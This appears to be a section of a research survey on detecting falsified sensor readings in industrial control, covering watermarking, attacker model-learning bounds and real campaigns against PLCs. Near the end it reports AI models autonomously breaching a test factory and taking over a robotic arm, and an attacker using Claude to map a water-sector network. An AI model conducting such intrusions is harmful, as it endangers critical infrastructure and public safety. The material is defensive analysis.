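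### How a watermark works

The alternative is a watermark, a secret random change to the commands. On the water tank, the controller could reverse its pump command for one minute at random moments. If this turns the pump on at a level of 51 per cent, the next reading should be 53. If the attacker is replaying a recording in which the level falls to 50, the mismatch exposes the replay immediately. With constant demand, the test does not impair control, because the level stays between 40 and 60 per cent.

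Most plants also have random disturbances, so one test signal is not enough. In the linear example, let the controller add a fresh random number φ to each command, with an average of zero and a variance of U. The detector knows φ, but the attacker does not. If the readings are accurate, each live reading satisfies

y′ = 1.1y + (−0.6y + φ) + w = 0.5y + φ + w

The detector computes y′ − 0.5y, multiplies it by φ and averages the products over many steps:

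- With live readings, the average approaches E[φ(φ + w)] = U.
- With replayed readings, it approaches E[φ(φ₀ + w₀)] = 0, where φ₀ and w₀ are the watermark and disturbance from the time of the recording. Neither has any connection with the new φ.

This test simplifies a correlation test that Weerakkody and colleagues describe. The detector can also use the ordinary residual, y′ − 1.1y − u. With live readings, the residual is w, which has variance σ². During a replay, it is w₀ + φ₀ − φ, and its variance rises to σ² + 2U.

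The watermark also disturbs the plant, raising the state's average squared deviation from (4/3)σ² to (4/3)(σ² + U). The table shows how many readings each test needs to keep both false alarms and missed replays at about 2 per cent.

| Watermark size, relative to the disturbance | Rise in average squared deviation | Readings needed: correlation test | Readings needed: residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
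| One-tenth | 1% | About 1,700 | About 86,000 |
| Half | 25% | About 90 | About 210 |
| Equal | 100% | About 40 | About 30 |

In a stable process with a reading every minute, the weakest watermark would expose a replay in a little over a day with almost no loss of control performance. The unstable plant leaves much less time, because with disturbances of 0.01 its true state typically passes 1 after about 35 steps of a replay, even if the replay starts with no gap. Only the strongest watermark in the table would raise the alarm before then, with little time to spare.

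Published designs make the same trade-off. In a simulation of four connected water tanks, Weerakkody and colleagues accepted a 30 per cent increase in control cost to detect replays with a 5 per cent false alarm rate. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) present an algorithm for linear plants with unknown parameters. It estimates the parameters while the plant runs and adjusts the watermark accordingly, and they prove that it converges to the best trade-off.

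### Nonlinear plants

For a nonlinear plant, engineers usually can't calculate a watermark's exact effect, so Chen and colleagues use two bounds. The first is a lower bound on how far apart two different watermarks push the estimator's predictions, which determines how easy a replay is to detect. The second is an upper bound on how far the watermark can move the plant's output. Their software maximises the lower bound while keeping the upper bound below a cap, α. If the noise is bounded and the watermark is strong enough, they can choose a threshold that gives no false alarms and no missed replays.

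That guarantee requires each command to affect the reading immediately. In a tank, the pump changes how fast the level rises, so the level responds only later. Engineers would have to add an artificial output to meet this requirement.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with a single flexible joint and a conventional feedback controller. One watermark switched randomly between two values, and the other came from a chaotic equation whose output never repeats. They ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. The table shows the share of replays they detected and the average delay.

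| Watermark | Cap α | Initial settings | Watermark, controller and estimator optimised together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random switching | 4 | 100%, 1.22 s | 100%, 0.66 s |
| Random switching | 1 | 69.5%, 13.15 s | 99.6%, 6.01 s |
| Chaotic | 4 | 100%, 3.79 s | 100%, 1.92 s |
| Chaotic | 1 | 87.4%, 10.28 s | 97.3%, 8.34 s |

Tightening the cap made detection slower and less reliable, as the linear example would suggest. Designing the controller and watermark together recovered much of the loss, but none of this was tested on hardware.

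### A watermark that changes strength

A fixed watermark disturbs the plant all the time, although attacks are rare. Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2026), in *DynaMark*, use reinforcement learning to vary its strength on machine tools. The learned policy controls only the watermark, while a conventional controller still drives the machine. It works as follows:

1. The policy receives the latest reading and the detector's current belief that a replay is under way.
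2. It chooses the variance of the watermark, up to a fixed maximum.
3. The controller adds a random signal with that variance to its command.
4. The detector compares the next reading with its prediction and updates the belief by Bayes' rule.
5. In training, the policy loses reward for a large watermark and for moving the machine off its normal path, and gains reward when the belief is far from 50 per cent.

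The belief that a replay is under way can change quickly. Suppose it starts at 5 per cent, and an alarm occurs on 0.5 per cent of normal steps and 69 per cent of steps during a replay. Ignoring uncertainty about when the attack began, one alarm raises the belief to 88 per cent and a second raises it to 99.9 per cent. However, the reward gives a bonus for confidence whether or not the belief is correct, so a policy whose belief stays near zero during a replay earns the same bonus as one that detects it.

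Aftabi and colleagues first tested DynaMark on a software emulator of a Siemens Sinumerik 828D machine-tool controller. The attacker replayed old positions while reversing the commands. On average, the first alarm came after about one step, and alarms followed on 69 per cent of the remaining steps.

Changing the reward shows the trade-off between fast detection and disturbance to the machine. A policy trained only for confidence raised the alarm immediately but pushed the machine about 100 times further off its path in normal operation. One trained only to save energy took 34 steps to raise the first alarm. Cutting the watermark's maximum size to a quarter also sharply increased the average delay, to 16.5 steps, which matters for machines that can't tolerate much disturbance.

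The hardware test used a stepper motor with a position sensor and control software similar to that of a 3D printer. The team trained the policy on an emulator of the motor, then ran it on the real one. The belief reached 100 per cent within five samples of the start of a replay. This shows the method can cope with real communication delays and timing errors, but a small motor is much simpler than a chemical plant.

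The comparison with other watermarks again used the emulator. Liu and colleagues' online method, designed for linear plants, produced almost no alarms. But it had to use one linear model for the whole motion, while DynaMark's emulator had a separate model for each of four movements. The result is good evidence that a single linear model is inadequate for this motor, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is the best remedy.

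### A watermark on a learned controller

A team that included the DynaMark researchers has also applied the idea to a learned policy. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. The policy receives measurements from the robot's joints and camera images with depth information. The attacker can replay the images but can't alter the joint measurements.

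No simple equation predicts the next image, so the team trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers and another to predict how those numbers will change after each command, including its watermark. The detector makes predictions four steps ahead, compares them with the images it receives and accumulates the differences. Another learned policy sets the watermark's strength, and its training penalized it for bringing the robot too close to the human arm.

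| Result over 30 simulated episodes | No watermark | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Replays detected | 0 | 29 |
| Median delay | – | 1.23 s |
| False alarms in episodes without an attack | 0 | 6 |

The zeros in the first column are not very informative. The belief formula compares how well "normal" and "replay" explain the images, and without a watermark both give the same prediction, so the belief can't rise. The six false alarms matter more. With so few episodes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 39 per cent, and even 8 per cent would interrupt a production robot often.

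Of the published tests, this one comes closest to a learned controller under a replay attack, but it ran only in simulation. The paper also does not compare how often the robot reached its target with and without the watermark, so it doesn't show how well the policy tolerates one. For DynaMark, Aftabi and colleagues prove that the machine stays near its normal path if its control loop shrinks small deviations. They could check that condition for the stepper motor from the controller's settings, which gave a factor of 0.9932 per step. A neural network has no such settings, and even a small watermark may move the plant into states that the policy rarely met in training.

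Some learned policies may not need an added signal. A PPO policy that still samples its actions from a normal distribution after deployment already varies its commands at random. If the detector records those random variations and the attacker can't see them, they can serve as a watermark. The policy has also already trained with this randomness.

### Attackers who can defeat a watermark

All these systems assume that the attacker doesn't know the watermark. The statistical-duplicate attack defeats them, because an attacker who reads the commands and has an accurate model can invent readings that respond to the watermark exactly as live ones would. *On the use of watermark-based schemes to detect cyber-physical attacks* (2017) found that a watermark with fixed statistics detects only attackers who don't try to learn the plant's dynamics.

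Some attackers don't need to see the commands. Suppose an attacker adds water to the tank through a second valve, raising the level by one point a minute, and subtracts the total rise from the genuine reading. The reported level still shows the effect of every pump command, including the secret ones, so the true level rises unnoticed until the tank overflows. Weerakkody and colleagues confirm that watermarks fail against attacks like this, where the error in the readings doesn't depend on the controller's commands.

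One proposed remedy is a "moving target", an extra system that engineers attach to the plant, with its own sensors and with behaviour that changes according to a secret random sequence. An attacker who disturbs the plant also disturbs the extra system, but can't calculate how to alter its readings to hide the disturbance without knowing the sequence. In a simulation with four extra states and two extra sensors, the detector easily caught an attacker who knew only the statistics of the sequence, but missed one who knew the sequence itself. The method requires additional equipment, and a plant that can afford that equipment may do better with a second gauge on separate wiring.

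Unlike message authentication, a watermark can reveal a replay by a compromised gauge that signs every message correctly, provided the gauge can't also read the commands.

### Responses to an alarm

DynaMark leaves recovery to future work, but Parameshwaran and colleagues tested an automatic stop. When the belief stays above 90 per cent for long enough, a simple controller takes over from the policy and slows the arm to a halt.

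Without this response, the robot came within 3 centimetres of the human arm in 20 of 30 replay episodes. With it, the robot never came that close, and the smallest clearance rose from 2.3 to 12.2 centimetres. Two of the 30 stops happened before the attack began. The stop works because the simple controller uses the joint measurements, which the attacker can't alter. One that relied on the replayed images would have been no safer than the policy. A stationary robot is safe only if the person doesn't move into it, a case the team plans to study next.

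If the plant can't stop, the controller could ignore all its sensors and rely on a model's predictions. This may work for a while in a slow, predictable process. If the model's estimate of demand on the water tank is wrong by 0.1 points a minute, the predicted level will be wrong by 6 points after an hour. In an unstable plant, the errors grow much faster.

Another response is to exclude only the sensors under suspicion. Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, tested this with a conventional controller on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The cart has a wheel encoder, a camera and a motion sensor, and their measurements overlap. For example, the encoder and the camera both measure position.

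The software tracks how likely it is that each sensor is under attack, and updates these likelihoods by tracing each alarm back to the sensors that could have caused it. When it excludes a sensor, it also recalculates its recent state estimates without that sensor's readings, to remove errors the readings introduced. If it is unclear whether a sensor is under attack, the software can choose a command for which the estimates with and without that sensor predict clearly different results. Like a watermark, this actively tests the sensor, but the software does it only in unclear cases.

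Andersson and Dán simulated each scenario 50 times and counted a failure whenever the pole fell. The alternatives were no defence, three filters that give suspicious readings less weight, and prediction without any sensors.

| Scenario | Alternatives | Excluding suspect sensors |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% failed | 0% failed |
| Encoder attacked for half a second | Some avoided failure | Lower failure rate than the alternatives |
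| Longer attacks, on one or more sensors | 100% failed | Lower failure rate than the alternatives |

The paper shows the method's failure rates under attack only in a chart. The version that could actively test sensors did better than the passive one, especially when the attacker targeted several sensors. When an attack on the encoder ended but one on the motion sensor continued, the passive version took longer to stop treating the encoder as suspect.

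The attacks added constant errors to the readings and were not replays. One scenario affected all three sensors, but only one at a time, so two uncompromised sensors always remained. If an attacker replays all three together, the software has no uncompromised sensors to fall back on. Excluding a reading is also a problem for a learned policy, which needs the same inputs it had in training. Engineers would have to replace the excluded reading with an estimate, which requires a model of the plant, or train the policy to work with missing sensors.

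### Alarms as a means of attack

An automatic response gives attackers another way to cause harm. Someone who only wants to halt production can send a few obviously wrong readings, without having to deceive the detector. In the simplified DynaMark calculation above, two forged readings that cause alarms would raise the belief from 5 to 99.9 per cent. If the plant shuts down at 90 per cent, the attacker can stop it again each time it restarts.

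An attacker may be able to cause a false alarm without forging any readings. If genuine readings arrive one step late, they no longer match the current watermark, so a test that expects an immediate response will treat them as a replay. With DynaMark, a false belief that an attack is under way could also make the policy strengthen the watermark and spoil the part that the machine is cutting. The fixed maximum on the watermark's strength limits this damage.

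Excluding sensors creates a similar opportunity. If two of three gauges report the same false level, a majority rule will reject the honest one.

Requiring several alarms before a shutdown prevents many accidental stops. Some rule like this is essential, because a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent means about seven false alarms a day with one reading a minute. But it only slightly slows a deliberate attack, and it delays the response to a real replay. Repeated false alarms may also lead operators to raise the threshold or turn off the detector, which could let a replay succeed.

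A graded response would reduce an attacker's incentive to trigger alarms. After the first alarm, the controller could switch to a separately wired gauge, or someone could check the tank. The plant would shut down only after a second, independent sign of danger, so the attacker would have to falsify both sources to force a shutdown.

None of these studies tests an attacker who provokes alarms on purpose, and none measures the cost of unnecessary shutdowns. No published trial has tested a watermark on a learned controller running physical equipment. Such a trial would need months of normal operation to measure how often the system stops by mistake, and replays that begin at unpredictable times. It should also include an attacker who tries to trigger the response, and count both the lost production and the damage the response prevents.

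## What an attacker must know, and what attackers have done

A watermark works only while the attacker can't read the commands, and a residual test works only while the attacker lacks a good model of the plant. How well they protect a real plant therefore depends on how hard it is to get the commands or the model.

One view is that convincing false readings take rare expertise. Stuxnet's developers wrote code for the particular valves and pressure sensors at Natanz, and few groups could match that. The opposing view is that anyone who can read the sensor channel for long enough can learn what normal operation looks like.

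### How long an attacker has to listen

Khojasteh and colleagues worked out the listening time for their one-variable plant, xₖ₊₁ = a·xₖ + uₖ + wₖ. The attacker knows everything about it except the number a. After observing L readings and the commands that went with them, the attacker picks the value of a that fits them best:

â = Σ (xₖ₊₁ − uₖ)·xₖ / Σ xₖ²

Only the disturbance w makes this estimate wrong, and its effect averages out as the record grows. The detector checks whether the average squared residual is within δ of its normal value, σ². If 1/β is the average square of the invented readings, the attack raises the detector's average by (â − a)²/β, so a long test misses the attack whenever â is within √(δβ) of a. Khojasteh and colleagues proved that

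chance that a very long test misses the attack ≥ 1 − 2/(1 + δβ)^(L/2)

In the earlier example, σ² was 1, δ was 0.1 and the squares of the invented readings averaged 4, so β is 0.25. The attacker's estimate must then be within 0.16 of the true value.

| Readings observed | Guaranteed chance of escaping detection |
|---|---|
| 50 | None |
| 100 | 42% |
| 200 | 83% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 400 | 99% |

At one reading a minute, five hours of listening gives the attacker a 95 per cent chance of success. If the plant's owner halved the tolerance δ, the attacker would have to listen for about ten hours. But to keep false alarms at 1 per cent under this stricter test, the detector would have to average nearly four days of readings instead of 22 hours, which is a larger increase than the attacker faces.

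The guarantee holds for any control policy, including a learned one, if the plant is linear. It is also conservative. In a simulation, an attacker who had observed only 8 readings escaped detection more often than one who replayed a recording of 20.

Khojasteh and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the attacker's chance of escaping, which holds for any learning method. If a could be anywhere between −R and R, that chance is at most (I + 1)/log₂(R/√(δβ)), where I is the number of bits of information about a that the observed record contains. This limit gives the defender little assurance. In their own numerical example, it is 69 per cent for an attacker who has learned nothing, and it reaches 100 per cent once the record contains 0.44 bits.

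### The best possible detector

A test with a fixed tolerance ignores small errors for ever. Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020) asked how long an attacker could last against the best possible detector, which adds up the evidence from every reading. On average, each invented reading v supplies evidence of

C = (â − a)²·v²/2σ²

and the detector decides when the total reaches log(1/ε), where a smaller ε means a more reliable decision. The attack therefore lasts about log(1/ε)/C readings. With the same numbers as before and an estimate that is wrong by 0.1, C is 0.02. For an ε of 0.01, which corresponds to a confidence of about 95 per cent, the detector needs some 230 readings. The fixed-tolerance test would never catch this attacker. A real detector would do somewhat worse than the ideal one, because it has to guess what wrong model the attacker is using.

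The squared error in â shrinks in proportion to 1/L, so the time an attacker can deceive the controller grows in proportion to the time spent listening. Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti proved that no attacker who uses an ordinary learning method can do better than this, and that least squares achieves it. For the one-variable plant, the standard error formula for least squares gives C ≈ 1/(2L), whatever the size of the disturbance. At an ε of 0.01, an attacker who listens for one day can deceive the controller for about nine days.

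Larger plants are harder to learn. A plant with ten state variables has a matrix of 100 unknown coefficients instead of the single coefficient a, and by the same calculation a day of listening gives the attacker only about two hours. That is still longer than the 21 minutes the water tank takes to overflow.

The controller can shorten the attack by sending larger commands, which make the invented readings larger and any error in the attacker's model easier to see. Under the conditions of the theorem, halving the detection time at least doubles the minimum energy of the commands. In simulations in both papers, adding a strong random signal to the commands made attackers less successful for a given listening time. Khojasteh and colleagues attribute this to slower learning, while the later paper attributes it to the larger invented readings. The formula for â supports the later explanation,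 since larger states make the estimate more accurate.

These results assume that the attacker sees the exact state and every command, and already knows the size of the disturbance, the effect of each command and that the plant is linear. A distillation column, for example, is not linear, and its behaviour changes with the weather and the feedstock. If the plant stays close to one operating point, the attacker's record may also not show how it behaves elsewhere. The false readings would then look right until the controller did something unusual.

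### False queues at a traffic junction

Some attacks need no model. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, attacked a learned controller for the traffic lights at a simulated junction with the road layout and traffic of a real one in Cologne. Vehicles report by radio the length of the queue in each of eight lanes and how long the first vehicle in each queue has waited. Every ten seconds, the controller receives this information and chooses one of eight combinations of green lights.

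The attacker is a single sender on one of the four approaches. It can add non-existent vehicles to the reported queues in that approach's two lanes, but it can't remove vehicles or alter the reports from other approaches. It sees only its own approach and which lights are green. It uses this information to train a network to imitate the controller, then uses that network to work out how many vehicles to add.

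| Attack | Average wait with up to 10 false vehicles per lane | With up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Random number of false vehicles | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Imitation trained on one approach | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Imitation trained on the whole junction | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Always the maximum number | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

The imitation trained on one approach predicted the controller's choice 79 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the one trained on the whole junction, but the two did similar damage. The crudest rule was to always report the longest queue allowed, which required no knowledge of the controller and did at least as much damage. In a separate comparison at ten vehicles per lane, an attacker with the controller's entire network caused an average wait of 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 seconds for an attacker using the imitation. Knowledge of the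 controller became valuable only when Saleh and colleagues let the attacker change every number in either direction, which raised the average wait to 56.4 seconds.

It is obvious which way to falsify the readings, because a longer reported queue attracts more green time. The attacker's approach had a green light 66 per cent of the time instead of 46. Vehicles there waited slightly less than before, while the average wait on the other three approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. The attack also worked on five more controllers trained in the same way. With up to ten false vehicles per lane, the average wait with these controllers rose from about 5.4 seconds to between 10.0 and 13.3.

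None of these attackers had to avoid a detector. A queue that stays 20 vehicles long while its light is green most of the time is suspicious, and Saleh and colleagues suggest checking how fast reported queues grow. The study therefore shows that causing harm can be easy, but it did not test how hard it is to do so undetected. The attackers also send their own reports instead of intercepting anyone else's, so message authentication would not stop a sender with valid credentials.

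Even with 20 false vehicles per lane, the learned controller kept the average wait below 38.9 seconds, the average under a fixed timetable. Switching to the timetable after an alarm would make this attack impossible, but the average driver would wait longer than during the attack.

### Stealthy attacks on vehicles

Hidden harm needs more preparation. ISO/SAE 21434, a security standard for road vehicles, judges how feasible an attack is by the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the system and window of opportunity. ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that most published stealthy attacks assume a great deal of all three. Their attacker has no model of the vehicle or the detector, only recordings of normal driving:

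1. One network learns to predict the target sensor's reading from its past readings and from the other sensors. Its errors on the recordings set a limit, which 99 per cent of them stay below.
2. A second network, which has memory, decides how far each false reading should be from the prediction. Training rewards it for moving away from the true reading and penalises it for exceeding the limit.
3. A third network learns to tell false sequences from genuine ones, and the second learns to fool it.

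The first test used a simulated electric vehicle that measured its rate of turn, heading and position in the lane. The attacker falsified only the position reading. During a lane change, the vehicle strayed up to 2.51 metres off course and spent 3.37 seconds outside its lane. A standard residual test raised an alarm on 0.7 per cent of steps, slightly less often than in normal driving.

Removing parts of the attack shows what the attacker needs. Without memory, the attack set off the alarm on 66 per cent of steps. Without access to the other two sensors, it stayed hidden, but the largest deviation fell to 0.83 metres.

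In a second test, the attack ran in real time against a simulated truck on industrial test hardware. The truck's speed under cruise control rose to 7.7 km/h above normal, while the false readings exceeded the limit only 0.4 per cent of the time.

ud din and colleagues also explain how such small errors can do so much. In a plant where deviations fade by themselves, a small constant bias in the residuals produces only a limited hidden error. In one where they neither fade nor grow, the hidden error increases with every step. The water tank is of the second kind. If the reported level drifts away from the true one by a hundredth of a point each minute, the gap is 14 points after a day.

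The study tested five published intrusion detectors, each set to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of normal samples. Two of them use only the falsified sensor's readings and flagged 0.1 per cent of the attack. The other three compare several sensors and flagged between 23 and 28 per cent, because the vehicle's real movement still appeared in the readings the attacker had not changed.

ud din and colleagues stress that even detectors trained on examples of this attack missed about three-quarters of the samples. But a defender doesn't have to judge each sample separately. If the flags were spread evenly, an alarm that sounds when more than 10 of the last 100 samples are flagged would almost never sound in normal driving and would nearly always catch the attack. Checking sensors against one another may therefore work better than the percentages suggest, provided that at least one relevant sensor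 is out of the attacker's reach.

Both vehicles had conventional controllers. The nearest evidence for learned ones is Fan and colleagues' attack on robot controllers, which needed 20 recordings and a simulator of the task.

### Late signals on an industrial testbed

*Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, January 2026) reports an attack on real industrial equipment. The testbed mixes liquids under the control of a Siemens PLC running an ordinary program. The attacker sits between the PLC and the equipment that connects it to the level meter and the valves. It mostly delays messages rather than changing their contents, aiming to spoil the mixture and wear out the valves.

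Two reinforcement learning agents carry out the attack. One decides when to act and how long to delay messages, and the other chooses which messages to delay. Training rewards them for disturbing the process and for looking normal.

Here, knowledge of the defences made a large difference. Pasikhani and colleagues tested the attack against five neural-network detectors and measured how much it reduced the share of attacks they caught:

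| What the attacker knows about the detector | Reduction in attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17–28% |
| Some features | 29–69% |
| Everything | Up to 99.95% |

A detector that had worked well before was still fairly likely to catch an attacker who had only watched the process. The study did not test detectors that check physical rules, such as whether the level rises when the inlet valve is open. Message authentication without timestamps would not expose the delays. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to suit slow mixing and dosing processes, where small delays are hard to tell from ordinary variations, and to work less well on fast machinery.

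### The 2026 attacks on American controllers

Attackers in the field have mostly used more direct methods than man-in-the-middle attacks. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory that the FBI wrote with six other US government bodies in April and updated in July, describes a campaign against PLCs that their owners had left reachable from the internet. The campaign has been under way since at least March. Its victims include water utilities, energy companies and local governments, and some suffered disruption and financial losses.

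The attackers connected to poorly configured PLCs with the manufacturers' programming software and copied the project files, which contain the control program. They then altered or deleted parts of the program and changed the data on operators' screens. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one site, the attackers loaded a program that kept the normal control functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits.

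A false display and a false reading are different attacks. Suppose the water tank is 95 per cent full and the attacker makes the operators' screen show 50. The controller still receives 95 and switches the pump off, so the false display does no harm by itself. It becomes dangerous if the attacker has also changed the controller's program, because the operators can't see the result. If the attacker instead sends the false 50 to the controller, even a sound, unaltered program can make the wrong decision.

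The FBI account of the damage describes the first kind of deception, combined with altered programs, but not false readings sent to a controller. An attacker who can rewrite a PLC's program has little reason to send that PLC false readings.

The campaign is still relevant to the dispute over how much an attacker must know. A project file can list a plant's sensors, set points and alarm limits, so an attacker who copies it may learn in minutes what would take weeks of eavesdropping. The disabled shutdown functions also show why interlocks belong on separate equipment.

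Other attacks on water systems followed. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, reported in August that Iran-linked groups were suspected of a series of attacks on US utilities, which had led to calls for minimum security standards. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven states within six months, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a gas-turbine plant in the United Kingdom for four days.

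None of these accounts describes an attack on the sensor channel of a reinforcement learning controller. This is weak evidence that such controllers are safe, because few plants use them and operators might mistake a well-made attack for a worn sensor or a bad batch.

### AI models inside a test factory

In October 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen reported on a test in which leading AI models attacked a mock factory in its Virginia laboratory. The factory had hundreds of devices, including real industrial controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, on a network divided into the usual zones. According to Help Net Security, the models received only the network's boundaries, with no engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems. They met all eight of the firm's objectives, the last of which was to find the robotic arm, take control of it and move it. The models needed a person's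 approval before any physical action.

In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models down, but the models often found a way around them. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. The main change was speed, since a single run did work that used to take several specialists days.

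A model found a gateway with open, authenticated sessions to 14 devices, including every PLC it had discovered. It identified this gateway as a point from which it could command the controllers and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. An attacker who controls such a gateway could send a learned controller false readings that pass authentication, and falsify the readings of a second gauge on the same gateway to match.

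But the reported objectives don't include the hardest part of a stealthy attack, keeping false readings consistent with a physical process for hours while a detector checks them. Moving a robotic arm shows control of the equipment, but anyone nearby would notice it.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the result. Its web page *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises security services for industrial systems. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* covers another of the firm's reports on AI attackers, which tested 18 models and found that the firm's countermeasures cut their success by more than 95 per cent. The same article announces a new security product from the firm. The laboratory results may still be right, but the firm chose the objectives, built the network and decided how well to defend it.

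Help Net Security describes an intrusion at several Mexican government organisations that the industrial security company Dragos reported in May. The attacker used commercial AI models, mostly Claude, to map networks and identify a water-sector system as a possible route to industrial equipment. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. Dragos, which also sells security products, calls the case an intrusion into a water utility in its publicity for a talk on the subject.

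### Whether AI tools remove the knowledge barrier

To falsify readings without being noticed, an attacker must get onto the channel, work out which readings matter, learn how the plant behaves and avoid the detector. The Booz Allen test is good evidence that AI models can already do the first two quickly, and without help from an expert in industrial systems, on a network with ordinary defences.

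An attacker needs data more than expertise to learn how the plant behaves. An attacker at a gateway can record readings and commands, and the bounds for linear plants suggest that hours or days of recordings may be enough for a simple process. AI models can write the software that fits a plant model to the recordings, but they can't supply measurements from operating conditions that didn't occur during the recording, or from a sensor on separate wiring.

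The detector is probably the largest remaining obstacle for an attacker. Pasikhani and colleagues' attack worked far better when the attacker knew the detector, and ud din and colleagues' attack left traces in the sensors it didn't control. An AI model that found the detector's settings on the same network might solve the problem of not knowing the detector, but it would not remove those traces.

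The claim that stealthy falsification needs rare expertise is already doubtful for a simple plant whose readings all pass through one gateway, though it is more plausible for a large, nonlinear plant with independent sensors. Even attackers who have the expertise may keep ignoring the technique for a while, because rewriting the program of an exposed PLC is easier.

Better incident records could settle how fast the barrier is falling. For each attack on an industrial plant, investigators would need to establish:

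- whether the attacker changed the readings that reached a controller, the operators' screens or the control program;
- how long the attacker was inside before the first physical effect, and which recordings and project files it copied in that time;
- whether the false readings agreed with the sensors that the attacker had not touched;
- whether a detector was running, and when it first raised an alarm;
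- whether the attacker used AI tools, and for which steps.

If AI tools are removing the barrier, groups with no history of industrial attacks should start to send false readings that are consistent across many sensors, and they should need less and less time in the network to do it. If such groups still send frozen or obviously wrong values after months of access, something other than a lack of network skills is limiting them.

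The records would have to cover failed attacks and unexplained process faults as well as successful attacks, because the most convincing false readings are the least likely to be reported as attacks. To find them, a plant needs a log of its true state that an intruder can't edit, recorded from sensors outside the controller's network. Without that log, investigators would have only the readings the attacker supplied.
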